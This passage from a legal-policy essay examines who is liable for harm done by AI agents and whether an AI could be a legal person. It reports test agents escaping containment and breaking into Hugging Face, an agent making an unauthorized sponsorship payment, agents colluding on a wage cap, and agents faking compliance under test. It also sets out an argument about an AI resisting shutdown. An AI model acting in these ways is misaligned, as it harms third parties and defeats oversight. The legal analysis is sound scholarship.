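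Ferguson's warning about language is fair, and Bonta makes a similar complaint about talk of "rogue" AI. But investigators learned a good deal by studying the agents' goals. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. That suggests giving agents an acceptable way to give up, a precaution that someone who examined only the software's defects might have missed. Describing what the agents were trying to do does not make OpenAI any less responsible.

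### Two proposals in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, calls AI agents products and wants their makers to pay for the damage the agents do. The bill he announced would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

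The criminal part would not clearly cover the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI did not deploy its agents to commit a crime. The part on reckless design fits better. It would let a court consider whether OpenAI ignored a serious risk when it set up the test, and unlike the CFAA, it would not require an intentional break-in. Hugging Face would still have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

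The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That addresses the gap directly, because a developer could not defend itself by showing that nobody intended the break-in. Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. (*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* suggests another route, which is to count an AI's intent as the company's own.)

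Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. His rule would cover an agent that shut down a hospital's emergency room, but probably not the break-in at Hugging Face. He thinks existing law on negligence, defective products and unfair practices may cover some of the remaining cases, though he expects years of confusing rulings if Congress leaves the matter to the courts.

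The main argument against strict liability here is that it could discourage safety testing. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests meant to find out how dangerous they were. A laboratory that had to pay for every accident might run fewer such tests, and the public would then know less about the models it uses. But a laboratory could also spend more on containment. Without strict liability, Hugging Face may have to bear the cost of an experiment it never agreed to join.

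## Can the law treat an AI as an agent without making it a person?

Paul Ohm illustrated a gap in the law when he told senators to read "OpenAI employee" wherever a report used "AI agent". Several groups of scholars would fill that gap with a similar substitution. A court would assess what the AI did roughly as if a person had done it, then make a human or a company pay. The AI would have no property or rights, and nobody could sue it.

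Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that an AI agent can follow or break rules however the law classifies it. An agent that gathers data for a startup, for example, either respects the terms of the websites it visits or breaks them. Some legislators already write rules on this basis. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate the most powerful models, refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, cited in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025), would go further by making some developers strictly liable for certain injuries to third parties when the model's conduct would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult of sound mind did the same.

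### A wage cap that no manager agreed to

Suppose the hospital tells an AI agent to cut spending on temporary nurses. The agent bids for nurses on an online staffing platform, where a rival hospital across town has its own agent. The hospital's agent proposes that neither offer more than $60 an hour. The other agent accepts, and both keep to the cap for six months. Nurses who used to earn $70 an hour now earn $10 less. Nobody at either hospital told an agent to contact a competitor, and nobody read the messages.

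Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, the nurses have to prove an agreement between the hospitals. Fixing pay counts as price-fixing because pay is the price of work. Matching offers of $60 are not enough. If each agent had only watched the other's bids and copied them, a court would normally treat that as independent conduct, even though the nurses would have lost the same amount of money. Lawyers often describe an agreement as a "meeting of the minds", and here the only agreement was between two programs.

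*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses the closest real litigation, which concerns rents. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and that its recommendations pushed rents above the competitive level. In a private class action, a federal judge accepted that handing pricing decisions to shared software could plausibly be an unlawful agreement. By November 2025, 27 landlords had agreed to settle for a total of $141.8 million. But people at those companies had chosen to use RealPage, and the nurses can't point to a similar choice by the hospitals.

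The nurses could argue from contract law. Section 1 covers "every contract" in restraint of trade as well as conspiracies, and the American rules on electronic agents let two programs form a contract that no human knew about. A judge might therefore treat the cap as the hospitals' own contract, even though no court would enforce it. Another judge might object that legislators wrote those rules to make online orders binding, not to prove price-fixing, which is also a crime.

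### Intentions that a court supplies

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI does not have intentions as humans do. They worry that laws requiring intent could therefore give companies immunity for what their AI does. They propose two rules:

- Courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
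- Where the law would require a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI program should have to take reasonable care.

They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

Ayres and Balkin's justification depends on why the law considers people's states of mind. An American politician who sues for libel has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Without that rule, people afraid of making an honest mistake would say less. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program doesn't need the same rule because it has no liberty to protect and can't be scared into silence.

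This argument is convincing about the program, but the hospital would pay, and its managers can be scared. If that only makes them supervise AI agents more closely, little is lost. But if a prosecutor could use the same standard to imprison a manager for carelessness, the old reasons for requiring a guilty mind would fully apply.

Ayres and Balkin apply their rules to libel and copyright, not to price-fixing, but the nurses would have to prove different things under each rule. Under the first rule, the court would presume that the agent intended to lower pay, because that was the foreseeable result of the cap, and would hold the hospital responsible. The nurses would need little evidence beyond the messages. Under the second, they would have to show that the hospital was careless, for example by letting its agent exchange private messages with competitors and never checking them. Excellent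 controls would therefore protect the hospital only under the second rule. The first rule fits better with the principle that using an AI should not lower anyone's duty, because a hospital whose human buyer fixed wages could not usually escape liability by showing that it had trained him well.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar result by separating three issues. Status concerns whether an AI has rights and legal personhood, and they oppose granting it either. Attribution concerns whether a court should treat the AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and, if so, whose conduct it is. Governance covers practical arrangements such as regulation and compulsory insurance.

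They argue that courts have never needed direct access to anyone's thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller said he had signed as a joke, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, sometimes by combining what different employees knew.

Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five factors:

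- how far the AI chose its own actions without human control;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its design led people to rely on it;
- whether anyone can reconstruct why it did what it did;
- how risky the setting was, for example whether it dealt with patients or children.

The answer could differ by area of law, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a prosecution.

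The first two factors are ordinary evidence of purpose. The fourth and fifth are instead reasons to make proof easier for victims, since an agent does not become more purposeful when its reasoning is hard to follow or when it works in a hospital. A judge could apply these two more openly by shifting the burden of proof. Gervais and Nay also give the factors no weights, so companies have to guess how borderline cases will be decided.

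They support the first two factors with experiments. In 50 trials, they told an agent to build a working web server with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked files and similar faults. The agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. This is modest evidence, because nothing in the task encouraged it to switch.

In another experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software license 100 times. They always reached a deal, and they made up budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them. This result matters more for the nurses, because it suggests that a company that sends an AI agent to bargain should expect tactics that it never specified. (An AI coding agent ran both experiments and did the preliminary evaluation, with little human direction.)

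On this approach, the nurses would use the messages to show that the agent came up with the cap on its own and kept to it for six months. They would then use the hospital's instructions to show that bargaining over pay was part of the agent's job.

### The hospital as an employer

Both theories lead to vicarious liability because they let a court find the AI's own conduct wrongful. Victims then no longer have to show that a manager was careless.

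American antitrust law can hold a company liable for what an employee does against instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels*, a case from the 1970s, an appeals court upheld the company's conviction for taking part in a boycott of suppliers, although the hotel's purchasing agent had disobeyed his instructions. If courts treated AI agents the same way, the hospital would be liable for the wage cap even if it had told its agent to obey the law.

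An employer's liability for an employee's acts is limited to those within the scope of the job. Gervais and Nay argue that an employer who delegates more widely takes on more risk, so an instruction as broad as "cut costs" would make the hospital responsible for most of what the agent did to follow it. But an employer can also argue that an employee was on a "frolic", acting for private purposes outside the job. Treating the AI like an employee could therefore give the hospital a defense that it would lack if the AI were a malfunctioning tool.

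*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a test based on that limit, which sorts the stages of an interaction into three types. In pure tool use, the person controls each step, and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, one side sets the goal and the other works out or carries out the steps. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its aims or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user. The court reads the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its assigned task.

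One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorized it to contact people, but not to spend that money.

For drift, Yao combines the frolic rules with strict product liability, which shifts attention from the user to the developer. That could hurt the nurses' case. The hospital set the goal, and the agent chose the steps, including messaging the rival without asking anyone. If a court called this drift, the hospital might escape liability, and the nurses would have to sue the developer under product law, which does not usually compensate purely financial losses. A court would do better to hold that agreeing on a cap was within the agent's job, because it was an illegal way of doing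 exactly what the hospital had asked for. Human buyers also fix prices to meet their employers' goals.

### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues would put a legal duty on the AI itself. They want the law to recognize AI agents as "legal actors", which can act and have duties but need not have rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the other direction, since a baby has many rights and almost no duties. They accept that people should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. (They acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and they reject it as a model.)

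A legal duty on software achieves little by itself, because nobody can fine an agent that owns nothing. In high-stakes settings, the proposal would therefore require developers to build agents that refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments, where AI staff might carry out unlawful orders that human officials would resist, and where legal immunities often block lawsuits afterward. They want such agents to pass a test before a government uses them. They are less sure what to require of private companies, and list options from a duty of reasonable care to strict liability.

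Under one of these options, a developer would be liable if its agent was not designed to follow the law, broke a legal duty and caused harm as a result. The nurses could prove the last two points from the messages and their payslips. The first is harder to prove, because O'Keefe and colleagues expect even well-designed agents to break the law occasionally. The nurses might need tests showing, for example, that the agent proposed illegal deals in 20 of 100 simulated auctions. If it had proposed none, they would probably lose under this option. O'Keefe and colleagues treat liability for occasional violations by well-designed agents as a separate question.

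They also suggest ways to handle crimes that require a state of mind. A court could treat an agent as knowing whatever someone had typed into it, or use its written reasoning as evidence. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model really reached its answer, so it does not prove innocence even if it looks innocent. Alternatively, legislators could write separate offenses for AI agents, marked with an asterisk. "Price-fixing*" might cover any exchange of promises about pay between competitors' agents, whatever either agent "knew". That seems the most workable idea for the nurses' case, because the court could decide the case from the messages alone.

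Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that an AI could have duties without being a person, but warns that the scheme may reward simulated compliance. An agent could learn to obey the law only when it appears to be under test. A rule that makes the hospital pay for what its agent actually did is much less exposed to this problem than one that depends on test results.

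### The agent's behavior as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang use what they call an AI's operational agency as evidence about the people who made and used it, without giving the AI itself duties or intentions. The AI's goals are evidence of what those people intended, its predictions are evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were. The court then maps the links between the people, companies and programs involved, and divides responsibility among the people and companies.

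In the nurses' case, an agent built to "keep pay in line with competitors" would suggest that somebody wanted collusion, while one that pursued savings regardless of the consequences would suggest recklessness or negligence. If the log showed that the agent had predicted a deal with the rival might be illegal, the developer could not call the deal unforeseeable. The nurses would also want to know why nobody had blocked private messages to competitors.

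Under this method, unlike strict liability, nobody is at fault if the safeguards were sound and neither a reasonable inquiry nor the AI's own records revealed the risk. Mukherjee and Chang see this as protection for careful developers. They admit that some new behavior may be hard to trace to any design choice, and that industry standards may lag behind what AI can do.

The method also has a problem with price-fixing, because evidence of carelessness does not prove an agreement. In the RealPage case, Mukherjee and Chang find the agreement in software that competitors shared. If both hospitals had bought their agents from one vendor that pooled their data, the nurses could make the same argument. If the agents came from different vendors, the nurses might prove that both hospitals were careless and still lose, since the Sherman Act does not make a company liable for carelessly failing to prevent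 an agreement.

Using logs this way also gives companies a reason to keep fewer of them. To counter this, Gervais and Nay propose letting courts assume the worst about what a system did when the company that controls it can't reconstruct its actions.

### Should the rules depend on the kind of AI?

Ning and Ding propose sorting AI systems into three classes before deciding which rules apply. They score each system on computing, physical presence, social ties and capacity to think and plan, giving priority to social ties. Systems with few social ties, such as factory robots and recommendation software, would fall under stricter product liability. Makers and deployers of companion robots and AI tutors would owe duties of care, and the systems themselves would receive some limited protections. Only deeply integrated future systems would qualify for a limited form of personhood. Regulators would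 reassess a system after a major update, after perhaps a year of use, or when people reported that its relationships with users had changed.

Reassessment is sensible because a cleaning robot can become a lonely person's main companion without any change to its software. But prioritizing social ties suits emotional harm better than economic harm. The staffing agent has no body and forms no bonds, so it would probably fall into the lowest class, alongside a factory robot arm. A rule about price-fixing needs to depend on whether an agent can make deals with competitors.

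### An agent with nothing to lose

A person who fixes wages risks losing their job and reputation, and possibly going to prison. An AI agent has no wages or reputation to lose, so critics doubt that rules written for human agents can discipline it. Gervais and Nay agree about punishment, and reject criminal liability for the AI itself because nobody can punish, deter or shame it.

Supporters can reply that they want companies to pay, and companies do respond to costs. That answers only part of the objection, because the law deters both a human buyer and his employer, but only the company when the buyer is an AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that developers design an agent's behavior, so the law can require them to build agents that obey the law instead of relying on fear of punishment. If developers can't do this reliably, that is a reason to demand more supervision from the company.

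Another objection is that nobody knows what a "reasonable AI" would do. Jurors can picture a reasonable driver, but AI agents differ greatly from one another and change every few months. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard under which an agent should check its limits, be open about what it doesn't know, confirm its plans while it works and keep usable logs. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with a reasonable person who had the same information and abilities, so the standard would rise as agents improved. Ayres and Balkin largely avoid the problem by judging the people who design and deploy the AI.

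The lack of a standard for how a reasonable AI behaves matters less for price-fixing than for accidents. The nurses don't need an expert to explain what a reasonable AI would do, because no careful employer makes a secret wage deal with a competitor. The patient whose allergy record disappeared would need one, because even careful programmers sometimes disagree about which files are safe to delete.

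### Does talk of AI intent excuse the company?

Alan Chan and colleagues have worried that companies will blame their software, as has the FTC's chairman. Gervais and Nay see more danger in treating an AI's behavior as legally meaningless, because each company in the chain can then say that the system acted autonomously and the company decided nothing. If a court attributes the behavior to the hospital, the hospital can no longer use that excuse. O'Keefe and colleagues add that without duties for AI agents, a company could escape obligations by replacing its staff with software.

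These replies hold only if the rule places liability on someone who can pay. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the agent, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the developer. Unless the hospital or the developer must also cover the agent's share, the nurses lose 60% of their compensation. A statute that lets courts assess an AI's conduct should therefore forbid them to assign the AI a share of the damages. None of the four theories requires such a share, but a defendant's lawyer could easily propose one.

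### Would engineering work better than agency law?

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, both at Georgia Tech, argue that computer science can address most legal worries about AI agents without new rules modeled on those for human agents. According to *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* in The Regulatory Review, they think the technical infrastructure around an AI agent arguably constrains it more strongly than the law constrains a human one. An engineer can remove an AI agent's ability to contact a competitor, whereas an employer can only forbid a human buyer to do so. They also want AI agents to explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes.

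In the nurses' case, both measures could have prevented the deal. A manager who saw the plan for a wage cap could have stopped it, and if the manager had approved it, the nurses would have had the human agreement they were missing. But a message filter would not stop two agents from signaling through their public bids. A technical control also protects no one if the company never installs it, as the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents showed, and liability gives companies a reason to pay for the control.

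Desai and Riedl would also have developers draw on agency law's idea of loyalty when training an agent's values. But the staffing agent was already loyal, since it saved the hospital money as it had been told to. O'Keefe and colleagues address this limit of loyalty by placing an agent's duty to obey the law above its duty to obey the user.

An agent can also be disloyal without its user knowing. Christina Lee of the University of San Diego calls developers "shadow principals" because their hidden settings can steer an agent that supposedly works for someone else. A shopping agent might favor stores that share revenue with its developer, for example. Lee would adapt the duty of loyalty to cover this influence. If the staffing agent's developer had secretly set it to seek deals with other customers' agents, the hospital would have a good claim against the developer, but the hospital would still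 be the obvious party for the nurses to sue first.

### When there is nobody behind the agent

All of these theories require a human or a company that a court can find. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that enforcement matters more than legal status. She says that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the law could locate, question, prosecute and replace. But an AI agent can act without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for it.

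The nurses know which hospitals to sue. If one of the agents had been running on rented servers under an untraceable account, a court could find that it had fixed wages and still be unable to identify anyone to pay damages for what it did.

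## Should an AI ever be a legal person?

When nobody can be held responsible for an AI agent, one proposed remedy is to make the agent itself a legal person, with a registered name and money that a court can seize. Companies are already legal persons, although they have no minds.

### Powers that come separately

Lawyers disagree about what makes something a legal person. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) describes the traditional view that a person is anything with legal rights or duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents duties but no rights, which on this view would already make them persons. The view fits poorly with how courts treat animals. Laws against cruelty arguably give elephants rights, but American judges have repeatedly refused to call them persons.

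The legal scholar Visa Kurki treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate powers, burdens and protections. The bundle includes being able to make contracts, sue and own property, being responsible for harm, and not being property. Someone can be a legal person without having every part. A baby can own a house but cannot sign a contract to sell it. American courts convicted enslaved people of crimes even though the law treated them as property.

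Under Kurki's theory, legal personhood is a bundle of separable rights and duties, so a legislature could let the staffing agent hold a bank account and be sued without letting it vote or protecting it from being switched off. When Utah debated the question, a state senator asked how anyone would give a cow a driver's license. If Kurki is right, a legislature could make a cow a legal person without making it eligible for a license.

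### From an AI trustee to "electronic persons"

Lawrence Solum's 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. A trustee who mismanages the property may have to repay the loss, which an AI with no money could not do. Solum suggested insurance as one answer.

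In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for the damage they caused. The resolution also listed other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and was wrong to think that nobody could prove liability without the new status. They also argued against giving robots the legal personhood of a human, which would bring human rights, or that of a company, which requires people behind it. The Commission never proposed the status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

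### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that a company does not need people to own or run it. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) can write almost any rules for running it. A founder could set up an LLC, adopt an agreement that it will do whatever a certain program decides, put money into it and resign. The program would then control a legal person without being one itself. Brensing (2026) explains in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that Bayern relies on the law not explicitly requiring human involvement when an LLC is formed.

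It is doubtful that an AI could be left in permanent control of an LLC with no members. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks the founder's agreement can override that rule. Critics answer that legislators never meant to allow a company to exist permanently with no members, and that judges would not read the statutes as allowing it.

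Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, wanted to close off this possibility because people could use such companies to commit crimes and avoid responsibility. A 2021 federal law required many companies to report the people who own or control them, which would have made a company with no such people easier to spot. But in March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

An empty company would still be better for the nurses than an untraceable account. It would have a name and a registered address where they could serve a lawsuit, though it might have no money to pay them.

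### Trade as an alternative to conflict

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for AI rights, as a way to prevent violence rather than to compensate victims. It considers future systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, make long-term plans and have goals their developers did not want. The argument does not depend on whether these systems are conscious.

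Under current law, an AI system with its own goals belongs to its developer. If those goals overlap with the developer's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the developer has a strong reason to shut the system down or retrain it. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is shut down. The developer can foresee the resistance and has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither attacked.

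To illustrate the dilemma with invented numbers, suppose each side gets 3 from peace and 1 from war. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4, and its victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, because it gets 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had from peace.

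Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler remedies. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise not to shut it down is hard to make credible, since people may want to break it as AI becomes more capable. It also benefits the AI only by making people worse off.

They propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But courts can enforce small, ordinary bargains, such as computing power from people in exchange for a cancer cure from an AI. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and an attack would end all future exchanges. In the example, if expected trade adds 5 to the value of peace, peace is worth 8 to each side, while a surprise attack is still worth only 4.

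Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since a payoff of 1 is still more than 0. Trade rewards sides that trust each other but does not create that trust, and Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal is not a complete solution. It applies only to AI of moderate power. People can switch off a weak system, while one that could reliably overpower humanity may not need anything from us. An AI that earns money could also buy more computers and become too powerful for the argument to apply.

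The proposal also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that explains why a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by paying them for some tasks and spending its own time on more valuable ones. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the pay would be enough to live on.

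*Against Coercion* (2026) would also give an AI ownership of its own weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, as a right that nobody could take away. This would conflict with existing safeguards. For example, a regulator who found patients' details in the weights could no longer simply order the developer to erase or retrain the model.

### A person that the law creates or one that it recognizes

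*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. A company is a fictional person, which the law creates and can abolish. So is a river with legal personhood, because the person is really an organization of people with rights and duties concerning the river. A human being is a non-fictional person, whom the law recognizes but does not create. The United Nations calls this recognition legal identity. It normally begins with a birth certificate, ends with a death certificate and brings basic rights, including the right to life and freedom from slavery.

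If the staffing agent were a fictional person, the hospital could still switch off the software and the legislature could abolish the entity. If it had a legal identity, switching it off might require a court hearing, and owning it might count as slavery. Alexander and colleagues think the law can treat today's systems as objects, but they tentatively favor legal identity for some advanced future systems. They worry that the law will otherwise become inconsistent when people try to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free.

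Courts could avoid contradiction by treating an AI as they would a car and refusing all three requests. The case for legal identity therefore depends mostly on whether an AI has interests of its own. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. A mistake in either direction could be serious. Liebman points out that a programmer might one day create billions of suffering beings with a few keystrokes, but that giving billions of company-controlled systems the vote could wreck an election.

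### Who would hide behind the new person?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personhood in a 2017 article, *Of, For, and by the People*. They argued that people could use an artificial person to shield themselves from liability, and that victims would have no real remedy against an entity that nobody can punish. A company cannot go to prison, but its directors can, and its shareholders lose money when it pays damages. If an AI person went bankrupt, the people who profited from its work might lose nothing.

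This problem has arisen before with the International Tin Council, which several governments set up to stabilize the price of tin. When the council ran out of money in 1985, it owed banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts held that it was a separate legal person, so its creditors could not collect from its member governments.

Supporters of AI personhood can answer that company law has tools against such abuse. A legislature could refuse to register an AI until it had minimum capital and insurance. Courts can also make owners pay when they misuse a company to escape its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Brensing quotes Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who say that AI agents that can be sued would need assets a court could seize. Brensing would put each AI in an operating company beneath a holding company that people control.

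These measures would protect the nurses, but most do not require AI personhood. A legislature could make the hospital insure its agent, as drivers insure their cars. Even a separate fund does not require personhood. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) observes that some arguments for AI personality draw on the history of slavery. Under Roman law a slave was property, but a master could set aside money for the slave to trade with, and creditors could usually claim against the master up to the value of that fund.

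### Which copy is the person?

Suppose the staffing agent runs as 300 copies with the same weights, and one copy agrees to the wage cap. If that copy is the legal person, it could move its money to another copy and shut down before the nurses reach court. If the weights are the legal person, a judgment over this deal could freeze money needed by the agents of hospitals that had nothing to do with the cap. The developer may also replace the weights next month. Kolt cites an article on this problem, *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, and *Against Coercion* leaves it to public debate.

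A public register would solve much of the problem of copies for fictional persons. A company remains the same company after all its employees have left, because its registration defines it. A register of AIs could similarly link one number to one account and one insurance policy, whichever copies acted under that number. A register would not solve the problem for legal identity, because the rights would belong to the AI itself, and someone would have to decide whether deleting one of 300 identical copies was a killing or routine maintenance.

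### An AI without an owner

Personhood seems most useful when no hospital or developer is responsible for the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo and colleagues, 2025) compares an ownerless AI to a ship, which a court can seize and a creditor can sue. The law could similarly hold the AI itself responsible.

Alexander and colleagues argue instead that a lawsuit against a ship lets a court deal with the property of an absent or unknown owner, without making the ship a person. Such suits can be brought against ordinary goods too, as when the United States brought a case against 422 casks of wine. A judge could therefore freeze the untraceable agent's money without giving the agent any legal status. Finding the money would be the hard part, and personhood would not help, because people who set up an agent to evade the law would not register it.

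Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would give the agent a new owner. If it ran on a server that only one firm used, that firm would own it. If it ran on a cloud company's machines, the first person to gain decrypted access and take custody could keep it, and the government could offer a bounty if nobody wanted it. Fagan aims partly to stop people from avoiding tax by renouncing ownership of an AI that continues to work for them. The plan is less helpful to the nurses, because few people would claim an agent that owed six months of lost wages unless the law canceled the debt, in which case the nurses would get nothing.

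### Inventors, authors and the bans on personhood

Alexander and colleagues report that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but Liebman notes that the government never released documents to confirm this and thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested in court whether an AI can be an inventor or an author. He named his AI system DABUS as the inventor on patent applications in several countries. Authorities in the United States, Britain, Australia, Switzerland and the European patent system refused to recognize DABUS as an inventor because an inventor must be human. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington also held that an AI cannot be the author of a work under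 the US Copyright Act.

Those rulings interpret the words "inventor" and "author" and do not decide whether an AI could hold other powers. A company cannot be an inventor under American law either, although it is a legal person and can own patents.

Several American states have passed laws on AI personhood. Idaho passed the first ban in 2022, denying personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Its sponsor warned that robots in a planned Texas brothel had been about to receive workers' rights, but Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this. Utah's 2024 law forbids courts, agencies and the legislature to grant or recognize personhood in AI, animals, land or weather. An animal rights group challenged it, and in May 2025 a trial judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

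Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from its definition of a person, according to FastDemocracy. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus wrote in *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) that the sponsors were responding partly to reports of robots serving as chief executives.

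Other states have done less than some lists suggest. Liebman notes that North Dakota's legislature removed a ban from its 2023 bill and passed only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a ban in March 2026, but the bill stalled in the Senate (HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026)).

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which was still pending in June 2026, would declare AI nonsentient and prevent it from marrying, owning property or serving as a company director. Whoever directed or used an AI would be responsible for the harm it caused, and developers could be liable for defects. The bill would also let victims pursue a parent company that deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money.

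The enacted bans stop a state court from recognizing the staffing agent as a defendant with its own rights and obligations. They do not determine whether the hospital or the developer pays the nurses. They probably also let a court judge the hospital by what its agent did, since doing so gives the agent no rights or duties. A proposal to put duties on the AI itself is harder to reconcile with Utah's law, which defines personhood as having the "rights and obligations" of a person.

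Later legislatures can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it objects that they close the question permanently. It notes that they have no expiry date and require no scientific review, and an expiry date would at least force legislators to reconsider them. A more immediate gap in the bans is that companies remain legal persons. If Bayern is right about empty LLCs, an AI could still control one under Idaho's law. Ohio's bill would block an AI from managing a company, but it would not cover an AI whose advice a human manager always followed, because that AI would hold no office.

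## What must be tested, logged and audited under each classification?

Ohio could enforce a ban on AI systems serving as company directors only if somebody kept records of who really made a company's decisions. Most of the other rules in dispute also rely on evidence, and the evidence worth keeping depends on whether the law treats a model as data, a product or an agent.

### Auditing the hospital's coding assistant

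Suppose the developer trained the coding assistant further on the hospital's old support tickets, some of which name patients. An auditor who treats the model as stored data wants to know where the developer got the tickets and whether a stranger could extract a patient's name from the model. She can trace the tickets' source through contracts and file lists. To test for extraction, she can enter the opening words of 1,000 tickets and count how often the model completes them correctly. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, so she should run the same test on tickets that the developer never used. If the model completes 40 of the training tickets and only one of the others, it has almost certainly memorized some of the training tickets.

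A product auditor asks whether the developer tested the assistant on a realistic database before selling it, and what it changed when a test failed. She needs the test reports, update history and customer complaints. She should also check that the safeguards were switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot would probably have missed it.

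If the law assesses the assistant's conduct, the main question is who authorized it to delete the allergy table. The log should show the programmer's request, each command, the permission it relied on and any warning the assistant ignored. If "free up disk space" is the only instruction before the deletion, nobody approved deleting medical records. The auditor also has to determine whether the assistant would do it again. She can't learn that from the log of one accident, so she would have to test the assistant and then decide whether its behavior in tests predicts its behavior at work.

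### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in one incident. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

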